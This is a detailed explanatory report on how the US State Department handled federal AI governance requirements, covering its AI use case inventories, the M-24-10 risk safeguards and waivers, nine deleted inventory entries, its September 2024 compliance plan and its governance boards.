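# How the US State Department Met Federal AI Governance Rules: Use Case Inventories, Risk Controls and Compliance Plans

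## The federal rules and the State Department office that had to meet them

The Department of State, the US foreign ministry, runs embassies, decides visa applications and issues passports, and it uses artificial intelligence (AI) in some of this work. Federal rules dating from December 2020 require civilian agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI use cases, the specific tasks for which they use AI. Rules from March 2024 added safeguards for uses that can affect people's rights or safety, and required each agency to publish a plan explaining how it will comply. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, writes the detailed instructions. At State, the Chief Data and AI Officer (CDAO) is responsible for following them, along with the office the CDAO leads, the Center for Analytics (CfA).

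### From an executive order to a statute

GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three guidance documents that contained AI requirements for federal agencies. Only a few of them matter for the inventory and the compliance plan.

The inventory requirement comes from *Executive Order 13960*, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2020. The order required each agency to list its "non-classified and non-sensitive" AI use cases every year, including planned ones, and to publish the list within 120 days of finishing it, as far as practicable. It also set out nine principles for government AI, including accuracy, traceability and regular monitoring. Agencies had to check existing applications for inconsistencies with the order, then either plan a fix or retire the application. But the order did not distinguish between a tool that sorts news clippings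 and one that assesses people, and it gave outsiders no right they could enforce in court.

Congress acted later the same month. The AI in Government Act of 2020, whose text CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes* reproduce, gave OMB 270 days to issue a memorandum on agency use of AI. Each agency then had 180 days to post either a plan for achieving consistency with the memorandum, which is the origin of the compliance plan, or a written statement that it neither used AI nor expected to. OMB issued the memorandum about two and a half years late.

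The Advancing American AI Act, enacted on December 23, 2022, made the inventory a statutory requirement. For five years, OMB was to require an inventory from every agency except the Department of Defense and have agencies publish their lists. Like the 2020 order, the Act let agencies withhold information protected by other laws, including sensitive law enforcement and national security information.

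President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. It called for a chief AI officer in each agency and gave OMB a new basis for collecting inventories. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but agencies still had to produce inventories because Congress had by then required them. OMB kept both the inventory and the compliance plan when it replaced its 2024 rules with memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025.

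### What M-24-10 required

OMB set the 2024 rules in memorandum M-24-10. It published a draft two days after President Biden's order and took comments until December 5, 2023, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). The final version, signed by OMB director Shalanda Young, came out on March 28, 2024. Friedler (2026), in a law journal article on M-24-10 and its successor, traces their protections to earlier work by civil society groups, academics and government on civil rights harms from AI. That history helps explain why so much of M-24-10 deals with discrimination, notice and appeal.

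*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024) gave agencies 60 days to name a chief AI officer. In the large departments, including State, the post had to carry senior executive rank. An agency could give the job to its existing chief data officer or chief information officer if that person had significant AI expertise.

Large departments also had 60 days to convene an AI governance board. The deputy secretary had to chair it, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair, and neither could delegate the role. The full board had to meet at least twice a year and include senior officials for privacy, civil rights, cybersecurity, procurement, budget and law, among others. Agencies only had to consider inviting their inspector general, the internal watchdog.

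The compliance plan fell due within 180 days, which meant late September 2024, and then every two years until 2036.

Agencies had to update their inventories at least once a year and, from 2024, mark which use cases affected rights or safety and report how they were managing the risks. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) directed agencies to include a use case when in doubt. They had to keep retired use cases in the inventory, marked as no longer in use, but could remove entries that no longer met the criteria for inclusion. Agencies also had to justify withholding a use case from the public. They could not withhold one because the tool was not public-facing, or because disclosure would reveal inefficiency, error or a violation of law, or cause embarrassment. The 2024 inventories were due on December 16, 2024.

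### Which uses counted as rights-impacting or safety-impacting

M-24-10 depends largely on its definitions of rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI. AI is rights-impacting if its output "serves as a principal basis for a decision or action" about a specific person or entity, and that decision or action has a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, civil liberties or privacy; their equal opportunities, such as access to employment or housing; or their access to critical government services. AI is safety-impacting if its output triggers an action, or is a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life or well-being, the climate or environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets. Strategic assets include information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified.

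An AI tool is therefore not covered merely because it contributes to a decision. Its output has to be "a principal basis" for the decision, a phrase M-24-10 does not define. Because the wording is "a" rather than "the", a tool may still be covered when an official weighs its score alongside other evidence. Each agency had to judge for itself when a tool's output met that standard.

One of State's own projects shows how hard that judgment can be. The State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023), a set of slides for a federal advisory committee, describes a model that learned from past human decisions which 25-year-old classified cables to release. The model gave each cable a score from 0 to 1. Low scores meant declassify, high scores meant withhold, and people reviewed the cables in between. On a test set of 78,023 cables from 1997, the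 model gave a confident answer for about 64 percent. It marked 48,707 for release, of which human reviewers had withheld 346. The department then ran the model on the 1998 cables, where more than 72,000 confident decisions needed "only minimal human quality control". The score was probably the principal basis for releasing any of those cables, which held classified information. The model therefore arguably meets the definition of safety-impacting AI, though one could reply that cables that old rarely pose a significant risk to anyone.

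To reduce this kind of doubt, OMB attached lists of purposes that it presumed to be rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The entries closest to State's work are these:

- **Visas and borders.** Risk assessments about people who intend to travel to the United States, decisions or risk assessments on immigration or asylum status, the use of biometrics or social media monitoring to determine access to the border or to immigration services, and forecasts of individuals' migration. The word "visa" does not appear, but people who intend to travel to the country are exactly whom a consular officer interviews.
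- **Biometric identification.** One-to-many matching, in which a system compares one face or fingerprint with a whole database, when it takes place in publicly accessible spaces. A separate entry covers biometric identification in law enforcement.
- **Employment.** Pre-employment screening, hiring, pay, promotion, performance management and termination.
- **Translation.** Official communication with an individual where the responses are legally binding, and live interpretation without a competent interpreter present where the conversation directly informs an agency decision.
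- **Sanctions, export controls and buildings.** Enforcement actions under sanctions or trade restrictions, and control of access to government facilities. OMB classed these as safety-impacting.

The lists used a looser test than the definitions. AI used for a listed purpose triggered the presumption if it would "control or significantly influence" the outcome. The chief AI officer could rebut the presumption by determining, based on a documented risk assessment of that system, that it did not meet the definition. So a tool could significantly influence visa decisions and still be exempt from the safeguards if the officer concluded that it was not a principal basis for those decisions. The officer could not delegate this determination and had to report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary where the law allowed.

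A case from June 2025, when M-24-10 was no longer in force, falls into this gap. According to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI to help staff job* (2025), the department planned to use its in-house chatbot, StateChat, to pick the Foreign Service officers who sit on promotion panels. The panels would still decide the promotions. One could argue that choosing the panelists "significantly influences" a promotion, but it is much harder to argue that it forms a principal basis for one.

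### The safeguards, and the ways around them

For AI in either category, agencies had to carry out nine minimum risk management practices:

- complete an impact assessment covering the purpose, the expected benefit, the risks and the quality of the data;
- test the system under conditions close to those of real use;
- obtain a review from an office that had no direct part in developing it;
- monitor it for declining performance and for changes in its effect on rights or safety;
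- have people re-examine the risks at least once a year, with fresh testing;
- reduce new risks as they emerge, and stop using the system if they remain unacceptable;
- train the staff who operate it, including against automation bias, the tendency to favor a machine's suggestion over contrary information;
- identify the decisions that the system may not take without additional human oversight;
- describe the system to the public in plain language, through its inventory entry.

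Agencies had six more duties when they used rights-impacting AI. They had to look for significant disparities between demographic groups and mitigate them, consult the communities affected, and keep monitoring for discrimination. They also had to notify people when the use of AI led to an adverse decision about them, let them ask a human to reconsider it, and let them opt out in favor of a human where practicable. Many of these duties applied only as far as other law allowed. Even so, a consulate that refused a visa on the basis of an AI risk score would, in principle, have had to tell the applicant that AI had led to the refusal.

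By December 1, 2024, an agency had to have the practices in place for each covered use or stop using the AI until it did.

The rules allowed extensions and waivers. OMB could grant a nonrenewable extension of up to one year for a use that could not feasibly comply in time. The agency had to apply by October 15, 2024 and explain how it was containing the risks in the meantime. The chief AI officer could waive one or more practices for a system without OMB's approval, after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year and publish a summary with the reasons. The second ground is broad, and Young had also charged the officer applying it with promoting AI in the agency.

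### What the rules left out

M-24-10 did not apply to AI that forms part of a national security system. Under federal law, that term covers systems that serve intelligence or military functions and systems that handle information classified in the interest of national defense or foreign policy. The exemption affects little of most civilian departments' work, but a foreign ministry does much of its core business on classified networks.

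The inventory and minimum practices also did not apply to the intelligence community, which includes State's Bureau of Intelligence and Research. Basic and applied research was exempt unless its purpose was to develop a particular application for the agency.

Agencies had to count the uses that M-24-10 covered but that they could not lawfully disclose, and publish aggregate figures, including how many affected rights or safety. There was no such count for national security systems. State's public inventory is therefore a reasonable place to look for AI in consular services, personnel or records management, but a poor one for AI in political reporting or intelligence analysis. For example, the lack of an entry would not show whether an embassy used AI to analyze classified cables.

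### The Center for Analytics and its rulebook

State already had an office that could take on this work. The Center for Analytics, the department's central data and analytics unit, was part of the Office of Management Strategy and Solutions, under the department's top management official. Chief Data Officer Matthew Graviss led the center in 2023. When the federal rules called for a chief AI officer, the department combined that job with his. In *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10*, Graviss (2024) signs as Chief Data and AI Officer and describes the center as the "central hub" for applied data and AI. He left in February 2025, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Department of State Unveils Groundbreaking AI Strategy*. In *State Department Shares GenAI Playbook to Guide Federal AI Adoption*, Bordoloi (2026) reports that by August 2026 Amy Ritualo was Acting Chief Data and AI Officer and the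 center was part of the Bureau of Diplomatic Technology, the department's information technology arm.

The CfA also builds tools. It took part in the cable declassification pilot and, according to Bordoloi, led the development of StateChat. M-24-10 allowed a chief AI officer to independently evaluate a system, but barred anyone directly involved in developing the system from reviewing it. If one of the center's own tools had fallen into a covered category, the department would have needed an evaluator from outside the center.

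The department's internal AI rules predate both Executive Order 14110 and M-24-10. They form chapter 201 of volume 20 (20 FAM 201) of the State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual*, which also covers visas, personnel and diplomatic security. The CfA wrote the chapter, and the department released it in April 2023. Following the scope clause of Executive Order 13960 almost word for word, it defines an AI use case as AI that advances the department's missions, enhances decision making or provides the public with a specified benefit, whether alone or as part of another system. The chapter assigns duties to the "use case owner", the person or office responsible for a given application, and provides for collecting inventory entries each year. Graviss also cites it to support the department's requirement that a human review everything generative AI produces. Because the chapter is part of a standing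 manual, the department could revise it as federal requirements changed, and in 2024 it planned to publish its guidance on rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI there.

In October 2023 the department issued its first Enterprise AI Strategy, for fiscal years 2024 and 2025, which drew on experts from more than 25 bureaus and offices, according to OODA Loop. Its four goals were secure infrastructure, a culture that embraces AI, responsible application, and innovation. The strategy also made the CDAO responsible for coordinating policies such as 20 FAM 201, according to a passage reproduced by OrangeSlices AI.

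## The first public inventories and the nine deleted entries

For fiscal year 2022, the State Department reported 71 AI use cases to OMB, the fifth-highest total among the 23 civilian agencies covered by GAO's December 2023 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. The department marked only 10 of the 71 as fit for public release. GAO treated a blank answer as a "no", and State was one of 13 agencies that left out required information, so the department did not necessarily want to keep the other 61 secret.

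It is less clear when the public first saw a list. The State Department announced its "inaugural" inventory, compiled by the Center for Analytics, on a web page that was online by March 30, 2023. The announcement named the department's chief data scientist, Joel Nantais, as its responsible AI official, a role later replaced by that of chief AI officer. In 2023, *State Department shutters AI-based project that aimed to forecast violence and COVID-19*, an article in the government technology trade publication FedScoop, put the public list at "nearly 40" use cases. That is about four times the number the department had marked as releasable, so many of the 61 were probably blanks rather than refusals.

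GAO found other faults in the 2022 submission besides the missing information. State had described the stage of some projects in terms that were not among the permitted choices. It had also included research projects, which the rules excluded, because officials expected them to be used later. Officials told GAO that they had since removed 15 entries, about a fifth of the original list, because they were not AI.

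The same audit found that State had fully met all four AI requirements that applied to it: preparing an inventory, planning for updates, publishing the inventory and naming a responsible official. GAO cautioned that this part of its assessment covered only whether an inventory existed, not whether it was complete or accurate.

### What the archived page listed

The fullest surviving version of the early list is the State Department's *AI Inventory*, a web page that the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine captured on December 28, 2024. It has three columns, for bureau, name and summary, and 28 entries. They fall roughly into these groups:

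| Group | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Media, images and social networks | 10 | Sentiment analysis, topic sorting, deepfake detection, community detection |
| Logistics, payroll, budgeting and user support | 8 | Procurement data entry, supply chain fraud models, reading of pay forms, two help desk chatbots |
| Cables, records and other documents | 5 | Tagging of archived records, suggested addressees for cables, extraction of earmarks from spending bills |
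| Conflict and satellite imagery | 3 | Conflict forecasting, detection of burning, damage assessment in Ukraine |
| Other | 2 | Finding foreign-language texts for teaching, sorting countries into tiers |

Nine of the ten media entries carry the letter R, for the Under Secretary for Public Diplomacy and Public Affairs. Several of these tools belonged to the Global Engagement Center, the department's unit for countering foreign disinformation.

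Many of the 28 are simple software. One is a pair of code packages that save analysts time when they clean and chart data. Another is Apptio, a commercial budgeting product that can "extrapolate future values using several available formulas". OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* told agencies not to exclude a system merely because it was technically simple, which may explain why these are listed even though the department had already struck 15 entries for not being AI.

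The satellite entries are closer to what people usually mean by AI. The Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations used machine learning to scan commercial satellite images daily for near-infrared anomalies. Healthy vegetation reflects much more near-infrared light than burned ground, so a sudden drop in reflected light can reveal a burned village. A second program assessed damage to hospitals, schools and crop storage sites in Ukraine to help document war crimes.

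### Three of the tools in detail

**SentiBERTIQ** labeled the sentiment of each text an analyst entered. Its developers started with a multilingual version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. BERT represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different numbers in a text about rivers than in one about loans. The developers then fine-tuned the model on 2.2 million labeled tweets in English, Spanish, Arabic, and traditional and simplified Chinese. Fine-tuning adjusted the model's internal weights to reduce errors in its predicted labels, so that it could label new texts.

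The tool produced a spreadsheet with a sentiment and a "confidence interval" for each document. It is unclear what the second figure measured, because such a classifier normally gives a probability for each label, such as 0.8 for "negative", rather than an interval. The department did not disclose who had labeled the tweets or how often the model was right in each language. Accuracy on tweets would not have shown how well the tool handled newspaper articles, because a model trained on short, informal posts may do worse on articles.

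**Louvain Community Detection** has a one-sentence summary: it takes in a social network and clusters similar nodes into "communities". The name refers to a standard algorithm from 2008. The algorithm looks for groups with more links among their members than chance would produce, and it measures this with a quantity called modularity:

Q = sum over all communities of [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of links in the whole network, L is the number of links inside a community, and d is the number of link ends attached to that community's members. The second term is the share of links expected inside the community if links were placed at random.

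Suppose a network has two groups of three accounts. Every account is linked to the other two in its group, and a single link joins the groups. The network has seven links, and each group has three internal links and seven link ends. Treating the groups as two communities gives Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36, while treating all six accounts as one community gives zero. The algorithm would therefore choose the split.

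To find such splits in a large network, the algorithm starts with every node in its own community. It moves each node into whichever neighboring community raises Q the most, until no move raises Q further. Then it merges each community into a single node and repeats the process. The result depends partly on the order in which it visits the nodes, and in large networks it can merge small groups into bigger ones. A human analyst has to work out whether a cluster of accounts is, for example, a coordinated propaganda campaign or the fans of a football club. The department did not disclose whose networks it analyzed, or what happened when analysts found a suspicious cluster.

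The Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations was still developing **Conflict Forecasting**, a suite of models to predict interstate war, mass mobilization and mass killings from public political, social and economic data. The bureau listed tree-based methods, neural networks and clustering as its techniques.

A typical model of this kind learns from a table in which each row describes one country in one year and records whether a conflict began soon afterwards. A tree-based method splits the rows by a series of conditions, such as whether there was violence the year before, and estimates the risk from past cases that met the same conditions. A neural network passes the same indicators through layers of weighted sums. Clustering needs no record of outcomes because it only groups countries with similar profiles.

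The main difficulty is that these events are rare. Suppose mass killings begin in 2 of 200 countries in a given year. A model that always predicts peace would be right 99 percent of the time but useless. A model that flags 20 countries, including those 2, would miss neither, but 18 of its warnings would be false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on what officials do with a warning. The inventory gave no error rates or forecasting horizon and did not explain how the forecasts would feed into decisions.

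### What three columns left out

The page had no column for a project's stage, so readers had to infer it from the wording. Five entries describe plans or work in development. A few describe tools that were plainly in use, such as a bot that updated about 300 procurement records a week. The summaries of most media tools are in the present tense and could describe either a finished product or an experiment.

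Information on data and suppliers was just as uneven. The SentiBERTIQ entry is unusual because it includes the size and languages of the training set. The department named ServiceNow as the supplier of its chatbots, but rarely identified who had built the other tools. Entries could also omit a tool's purpose. In the inventory, the department described its deepfake detector only as classifying a picture of a face as real or synthetic. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the department used it on the profile pictures of foreign accounts that spread disinformation.

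The page also included no risk categories or safeguards. The department could not have labeled AI as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in its first list, because those categories did not exist yet. They existed by December 2024, but the page did not give readers enough information to apply them. One entry, for example, describes software that reads the forms behind employees' within-grade pay increases, checks the figures and prepares a file for approval. Pay was on OMB's list of presumed rights-impacting purposes. The tool may only have copied numbers, but a reader could not tell from the entry whether it did more.

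State published less than the federal instructions called for, though other agencies' inventories also had gaps. According to GAO, the 2021 instructions called for a contact and a life cycle stage for each use case. The 2023 version added the dates when work began and the tool went into use, information about the developer, and whether the use was consistent with Executive Order 13960.

Some known projects do not appear on the page. *State AI Pilot Results* (2024), a set of slides the department presented in June 2024, has a section on AI for Freedom of Information Act requests. The department had more than 20,000 such cases pending and spent $65 million a year processing them. No entry on the page mentions these requests or the declassification of cables, although an entry on the central records archive refers to "record discovery and review" and may have covered part of that work. No entry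 mentions visas or passports either. The department may have used no AI there or considered such uses too sensitive to publish, or the page may have been out of date.

### The nine deletions

FedScoop's *State Department trims several uses from public AI inventory* reported that the department had removed nine items from its public AI inventory and reassigned a handful of others to different bureaus. It dated the change to roughly a week after OMB released draft guidance for the 2024 inventories. OMB released that draft on March 28, 2024, the same day as M-24-10, according to FedScoop's *White House hopeful ‘more maturity’ of data collection will improve AI inventories*, so the deletions date from early April 2024.

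Nine listings did not amount to nine use cases. Two of them were second copies of tools that stayed on the page under another bureau: the tool that finds terms similar to a root word, and the one that analyzes cables about crisis training. The other seven listings covered six use cases that disappeared entirely:

- "Forecasting", a pilot that the department had applied to COVID cases and to "violent events in relation to tweets";
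- a Facebook Ad Test Optimization System, which the department described as a way to collect media clips from around the world;
- a Global Audience Segmentation Framework, for analyzing media reports from embassy public affairs sections;
- a machine learning tool for measuring public outreach, which collected and summarized the department's digital content worldwide;
- Behavioral Analytics for Online Surveys, a pilot that sought to gauge sentiment in a country beyond what people reported about themselves, and which had been on the list twice;
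- the Verified Imagery Pilot Project, which tested whether a service called Sealr could confirm the delivery of aid in conflict areas that staff could not reach.

The arithmetic fits the earlier count. Adding nine listings to the 28 on the archived page gives 37, which matches "nearly 40".

The department did not respond to FedScoop's questions about why it had removed or changed the entries. It may have removed the duplicates to tidy the inventory. It probably removed "forecasting" because it had ended the project, as a spokesperson told FedScoop in 2023. The spokesperson said the pilot was meant to test whether social media activity overseas was statistically related to the activity of violent extremist groups. The department would not say why it had ended the pilot, whether outside companies had taken part, or how accurate the predictions had been. For the remaining five use cases, the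 public cannot tell whether the department stopped using the tools or only stopped listing them.

The timing was awkward because, under OMB's draft, agencies "must not remove retired or decommissioned use cases" from earlier inventories and should mark them as no longer in use. The deletions did not break a rule in force, since the guidance was still a draft and concerned inventories not due until the end of the year. The Departments of Transportation and Homeland Security had also changed their lists outside the annual schedule. OMB declined to comment on the deletions.

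The final guidance kept the ban but added an exception, absent from the draft, for entries that no longer met the inclusion criteria, FedScoop reported. OMB later relaxed the rule further. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires an agency to report a retired use case as retired in only one inventory after the year in which it was operational. The case for keeping such entries is strongest for a project like "forecasting", because the public might reasonably want to know that the government tried to link tweets to violence and then gave up.

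### GAO's recommendation to State

In December 2023, GAO recommended that the Secretary of State ensure that the inventory included all the required information and followed the instructions. The department neither agreed nor disagreed, but it promised in its written reply to add the missing information and bring its published inventory into line with the instructions. It also proposed new wording for the recommendation that left out the phrase "all the required information". GAO considered the two versions very similar in meaning and kept its own, to match what it had told other agencies.

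In August 2024 the department told GAO it planned to update the inventory under OMB's new guidance, but gave no completion date. The inventory page archived that December still had three columns, although by then OMB required the department to submit a separate, more detailed inventory for 2024.

The recommendation was still open on January 28, 2026, more than two years after the audit, when GAO wrote to the department's chief information officer, Kelly Fletcher. That letter, *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2026), lists it among 95 open recommendations for Fletcher's attention, but not among the two that GAO considered priorities. The letter does not explain what was still missing. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio dated September 1, counts 148 open recommendations to the department as of August and does not mention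 the AI inventory. January 2026 is therefore the last date on which GAO is known to have considered the recommendation open.

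## The September 2024 compliance plan: boards, approvals and shutdowns

The department published its compliance plan for M-24-10 on September 23, 2024, one day before the deadline. Some agencies were late. FedScoop's *U.S. agencies publish plans to comply with White House AI memo* found 22 plans in a first search and reported that the Justice and Education departments said theirs would follow soon. State's 13-page plan, which Graviss prepared as CDAO, covers the yearly inventory and the boards that govern AI in the department. It also explains how the department intended to approve AI that affects rights or safety and shut down uses that broke the rules.

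### Four levels of governance

Graviss divides the department's AI governance into executive, strategic, tactical and operational levels.

At the executive level, the Enterprise Governance Board (EGB) serves as the AI Governance Board that M-24-10 required. The department's leaders also use it to discuss strategy and resources beyond AI. It has nine permanent members with equal votes: the two deputy secretaries, the six under secretaries and a representative of the Secretary of State. The Deputy Secretary for Management and Resources chairs it. The CDAO is vice chair when the board meets on AI, but is not a voting member.

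M-24-10 let agencies use an existing board if it included the required specialists. None of the nine voting posts on the department's board is specifically for privacy, civil rights, cybersecurity or law. The department could meet the requirement by inviting officials from those fields as advisors, but the plan leaves the list of advisors to the board's charter and names only the chief information officer as an example. The plan also doesn't state how often the board would meet to discuss AI.

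At the strategic level, the Enterprise Data and AI Council (EDAC) issues and coordinates AI policy and standards. It is also accountable for carrying out the department's data and AI strategies. The CDAO chairs the council, and its members are deputy assistant secretaries from across the department, the statistical official and the evaluation officers.

The AI Steering Committee (AISC) works at the tactical level, advising the EGB, the CDAO and the chief information officer on applied AI. Its co-chairs are the Responsible AI Official, who appears to fill the Center for Analytics' seat, and the Enterprise Chief Information Security Officer. Its eighteen voting bureaus and offices include the co-chairs' own, the Bureau of Consular Affairs (which handles visas and passports), the Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor, the Office of Civil Rights and the Office of the Legal Adviser. The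 committee therefore includes both the bureau most likely to want a visa tool and the officials most likely to object if that tool were discriminatory.

The Bureau of Intelligence and Research also votes, even though the minimum practices did not apply to it. The regional bureaus that supervise embassies have no vote, and neither does the Bureau of Conflict and Stabilization Operations, which was responsible for the conflict forecasts and satellite analysis on the early inventory.

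The committee's start date is unclear. According to the plan, the department established it in 2024. But Graviss (2023), in *Testimony of U.S. Department of State Chief Data & AI Officer (CDAO)*, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on November 15, 2023 that the department had already launched its committee and appointed a Responsible AI Official. The department's committee may have met for some months before it was formally set up.

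Use case owners make up the operational level. 20 FAM 201 makes them responsible for keeping their applications within department and federal policy. Under the plan they would also supply the inventory data, train and support the tool's users, carry out the minimum practices and switch the tool off if it did not comply.

### The yearly data call

The department compiles its inventory through a data call, a yearly request for information that the Center for Analytics sends out and manages. It works as follows:

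1. **Collection.** The center discusses the data call in the AISC and other boards, and holds information sessions and office hours for staff. Owners then report their use cases.
2. **Checking.** The CDAO "validates and verifies" each entry with its owner. In the same round, the department reviews whether the use affects rights or safety and whether it complies with the minimum practices.
3. **Clearance.** The CDAO sends the draft to the department's leadership. At this stage the department also confirms any decision to keep a use case out of the public list.
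4. **Publication.** The CDAO posts the final public inventory on the department's AI web page. The department also had to submit its inventory to OMB.

For 2024, OMB required every entry to state the use's purpose, expected benefits, outputs and stage of development. For uses further along, owners also had to report details such as whether the system used personal information and which demographic variables the model took as inputs. If a use affected rights or safety, they had to report whether anyone had assessed its impact, tested it in real conditions and evaluated it independently.

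Many of these questions were multiple choice, so an owner could report an independent evaluation without attaching it. Much therefore depended on how the CDAO checked the answers. The plan does not explain whether the CDAO would read the underlying documents or only discuss the entry with the owner.

The department also collects information on use cases that are exempt from individual reporting. It tells their owners about the exemption and reports only aggregate figures. The plan's criteria for these uses are confusing. It cites 20 FAM 201 and the legal definition of a national security system, but OMB wanted aggregate figures on uses that the agency could not lawfully disclose, not on national security systems. If the department followed its plan literally, its aggregate figures may have covered the wrong uses, or more uses than OMB asked for.

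A data call also relies on bureaus to recognize which of their products are AI, and the CDAO can verify only the entries they submit. The Center for Analytics and the Bureau of Diplomatic Technology had to approve any AI product before use. Comparing those approvals with the inventory would reveal some omissions, but the plan does not mention such a check.

### One use case from approval to restart

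The plan describes the controls in general terms. The following example illustrates them with a hypothetical State Department tool.

Suppose a consular office wants software that reads visa applications and gives each one a fraud risk score, which the officer sees before the interview. This kind of risk assessment is on M-24-10's list of presumed rights-impacting uses, so the planned controls would apply like this:

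1. **Choosing the product.** The office first has to look for a suitable tool among those the department already offers. If it finds none and wants to buy one, the Center for Analytics and the Bureau of Diplomatic Technology must approve the product.
2. **Approving the use.** The owner asks the CDAO for permission to use the tool on visa applications. The CDAO could instead rebut the presumption, and then the minimum practices would not apply.
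3. **Carrying out the minimum practices.** The owner assesses the tool's impact, tests it on realistic applications, checks for disparities between groups, and so on. Someone outside the project also has to evaluate it. According to the National Law Review, the agency then had to feed this evaluation into a release or oversight process, such as the security authorization that government software needs before it goes into operation.
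4. **Certifying compliance.** Once a year, through the data call, the owner documents and certifies that the tool still meets the requirements.
5. **Reporting changes.** The supplier replaces the underlying model, or the office extends the tool from tourist visas to student visas. The owner must update the compliance information. The plan provides for independent reviews at this point by the Responsible AI Official, the AISC or an approved evaluation body within the bureau.
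6. **Shutting down.** If the CDAO or the AISC finds that the use does not comply, the owner must terminate it. If the product itself is at fault, the department can withdraw its approval for everyone.
7. **Restarting.** The owner writes a compliance plan for the tool, and the Center for Analytics has to review and approve it before the tool goes back into use.

Requiring an owner to meet conditions before restarting a tool is sensible, because otherwise a bureau could pause the tool for a week and then resume using it. But the procedure does not make clear which practices must be complete before the CDAO approves a use. One sentence requires owners to implement the practices "mandated by the Department's policy priority before and after approval", which looks like a drafting slip. The procedure also sets no time limits for approving a use, investigating a problem or shutting a tool down.

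The plan also lacks a procedure for decisions that officers have already made with a faulty tool. In the example, the department might switch off the fraud score in June after finding that it was wrong about applicants from one country. Refusals that officers issued in May would still stand. Human reconsideration under M-24-10 would help only those applicants who knew the score had played a part.

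### What existed and what was still unwritten

The plan mixes arrangements that the department said were in place with others that it was still preparing:

| Already in place | Still in preparation |
|---|---|
| The EGB, EDAC and AISC | Guidance on approvals and risk management for rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI |
| 20 FAM 201, with its duties for use case owners | Any supplementary criteria for deciding which uses fall into those categories |
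| A team for independent testing, evaluation, validation and verification | Training materials on risk management, and further guidance for developers |
| Human review of everything generative AI produces | A plan for sharing AI code and models |
| January 2024 guidance on publicly available generative AI tools | An "AI Marketplace" of approved tools for bureaus and embassies |

The most important unfinished item was the risk guidance. The department intended to publish it in the Foreign Affairs Manual and the accompanying handbook after consulting its AI governance bodies and obtaining their clearance. On September 23, the December 1 deadline for the minimum practices was 69 days away, and extension requests were due on October 15. An owner who needed the guidance to understand the requirements might therefore have had to request an extension before it was published.

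The department had reasons for wanting its own version of the requirements in M-24-10, although a diligent owner could arguably have followed them directly. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) calls the OMB memoranda "intermediate instruments", specific enough for agencies to act on but general enough for many kinds of agency to adapt to their own needs. Friedler had contributed to M-24-10 while working at the White House, so this is partly a defense of her own work, but it describes the division of labor well. OMB could not tell a consular officer how to test a visa tool or notify an applicant abroad, so State had to work that out, and it had not finished in September 2024.

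The department had also not written its own waiver criteria. It relied on OMB's two grounds, as M-24-10 allowed. One of them permitted waivers for an impediment to critical operations, and a foreign ministry can plausibly describe many activities as critical, from evacuating citizens to clearing a visa backlog. Without more specific criteria, the CDAO would have had to decide case by case which of these justified a waiver.

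The plan for tracking waivers also fit poorly with OMB's timetable. The department would record requests during the yearly data call, and the CDAO would report the details with the inventory, but OMB wanted each waiver reported within 30 days. Since the department said it was following OMB's guidance, it may have intended to report on both schedules.

The human review rule is the firmest of the arrangements already in place. It covers all generative AI output "regardless of audience or other circumstance", but it is easy to satisfy on paper because the reviewer can be the employee who asked for the text and wants to send it. The testing team could provide a stronger check. It was to measure systems' initial performance and monitor them afterwards, following the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. The plan does not state how large the team was, whom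 it reported to or whether it would test every covered use.

### A promoter who also approves

The CDAO had to persuade people to use AI and also decide when they should not use it. Young assigned both jobs to chief AI officers across the government. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Section 6303*, which created the post at State, is worded more cautiously, directing the officer to "evaluate, oversee, and, if appropriate, facilitate" the responsible adoption of AI. In his testimony, Graviss described the work more simply, saying his team "promotes AI internally at the Department".

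The same testimony contains an example of how promoting a model can conflict with evaluating it. Graviss told senators that the department's model for declassifying old cables had been over 97 percent accurate in testing. According to test data in the State Department's slides, the model made confident decisions on 49,590 cables and agreed with human reviewers on 98.97 percent of them. But the reviewers had released nearly all of these cables, so releasing every one would have matched their decisions 97.85 percent of the time. Of the 1,065 cables that reviewers had withheld, the model marked 346 for release, about a third.

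This does not make the testimony false. The department added human quality control before it relied on the model, and some of the disagreements may have been the human reviewers' errors. But someone whose job is to find problems would have led with the third, because wrongly releasing a secret is the more harmful mistake here.

There is a case for making one official responsible for both AI innovation and risk management. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Stanford University researchers, notes that the original proposal for chief AI officers deliberately combined the two so that one official would balance them. An officer who knows the tools well can also reject a bad one early. The study found that 71 of the 80 publicly named chief AI officers held another senior post, as Graviss did, and that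 those at larger agencies saw advantages in a dedicated role because the workload was heavy. An official with two posts may approve a tool because they lacked time to review it properly, even if they had no bias in its favor.

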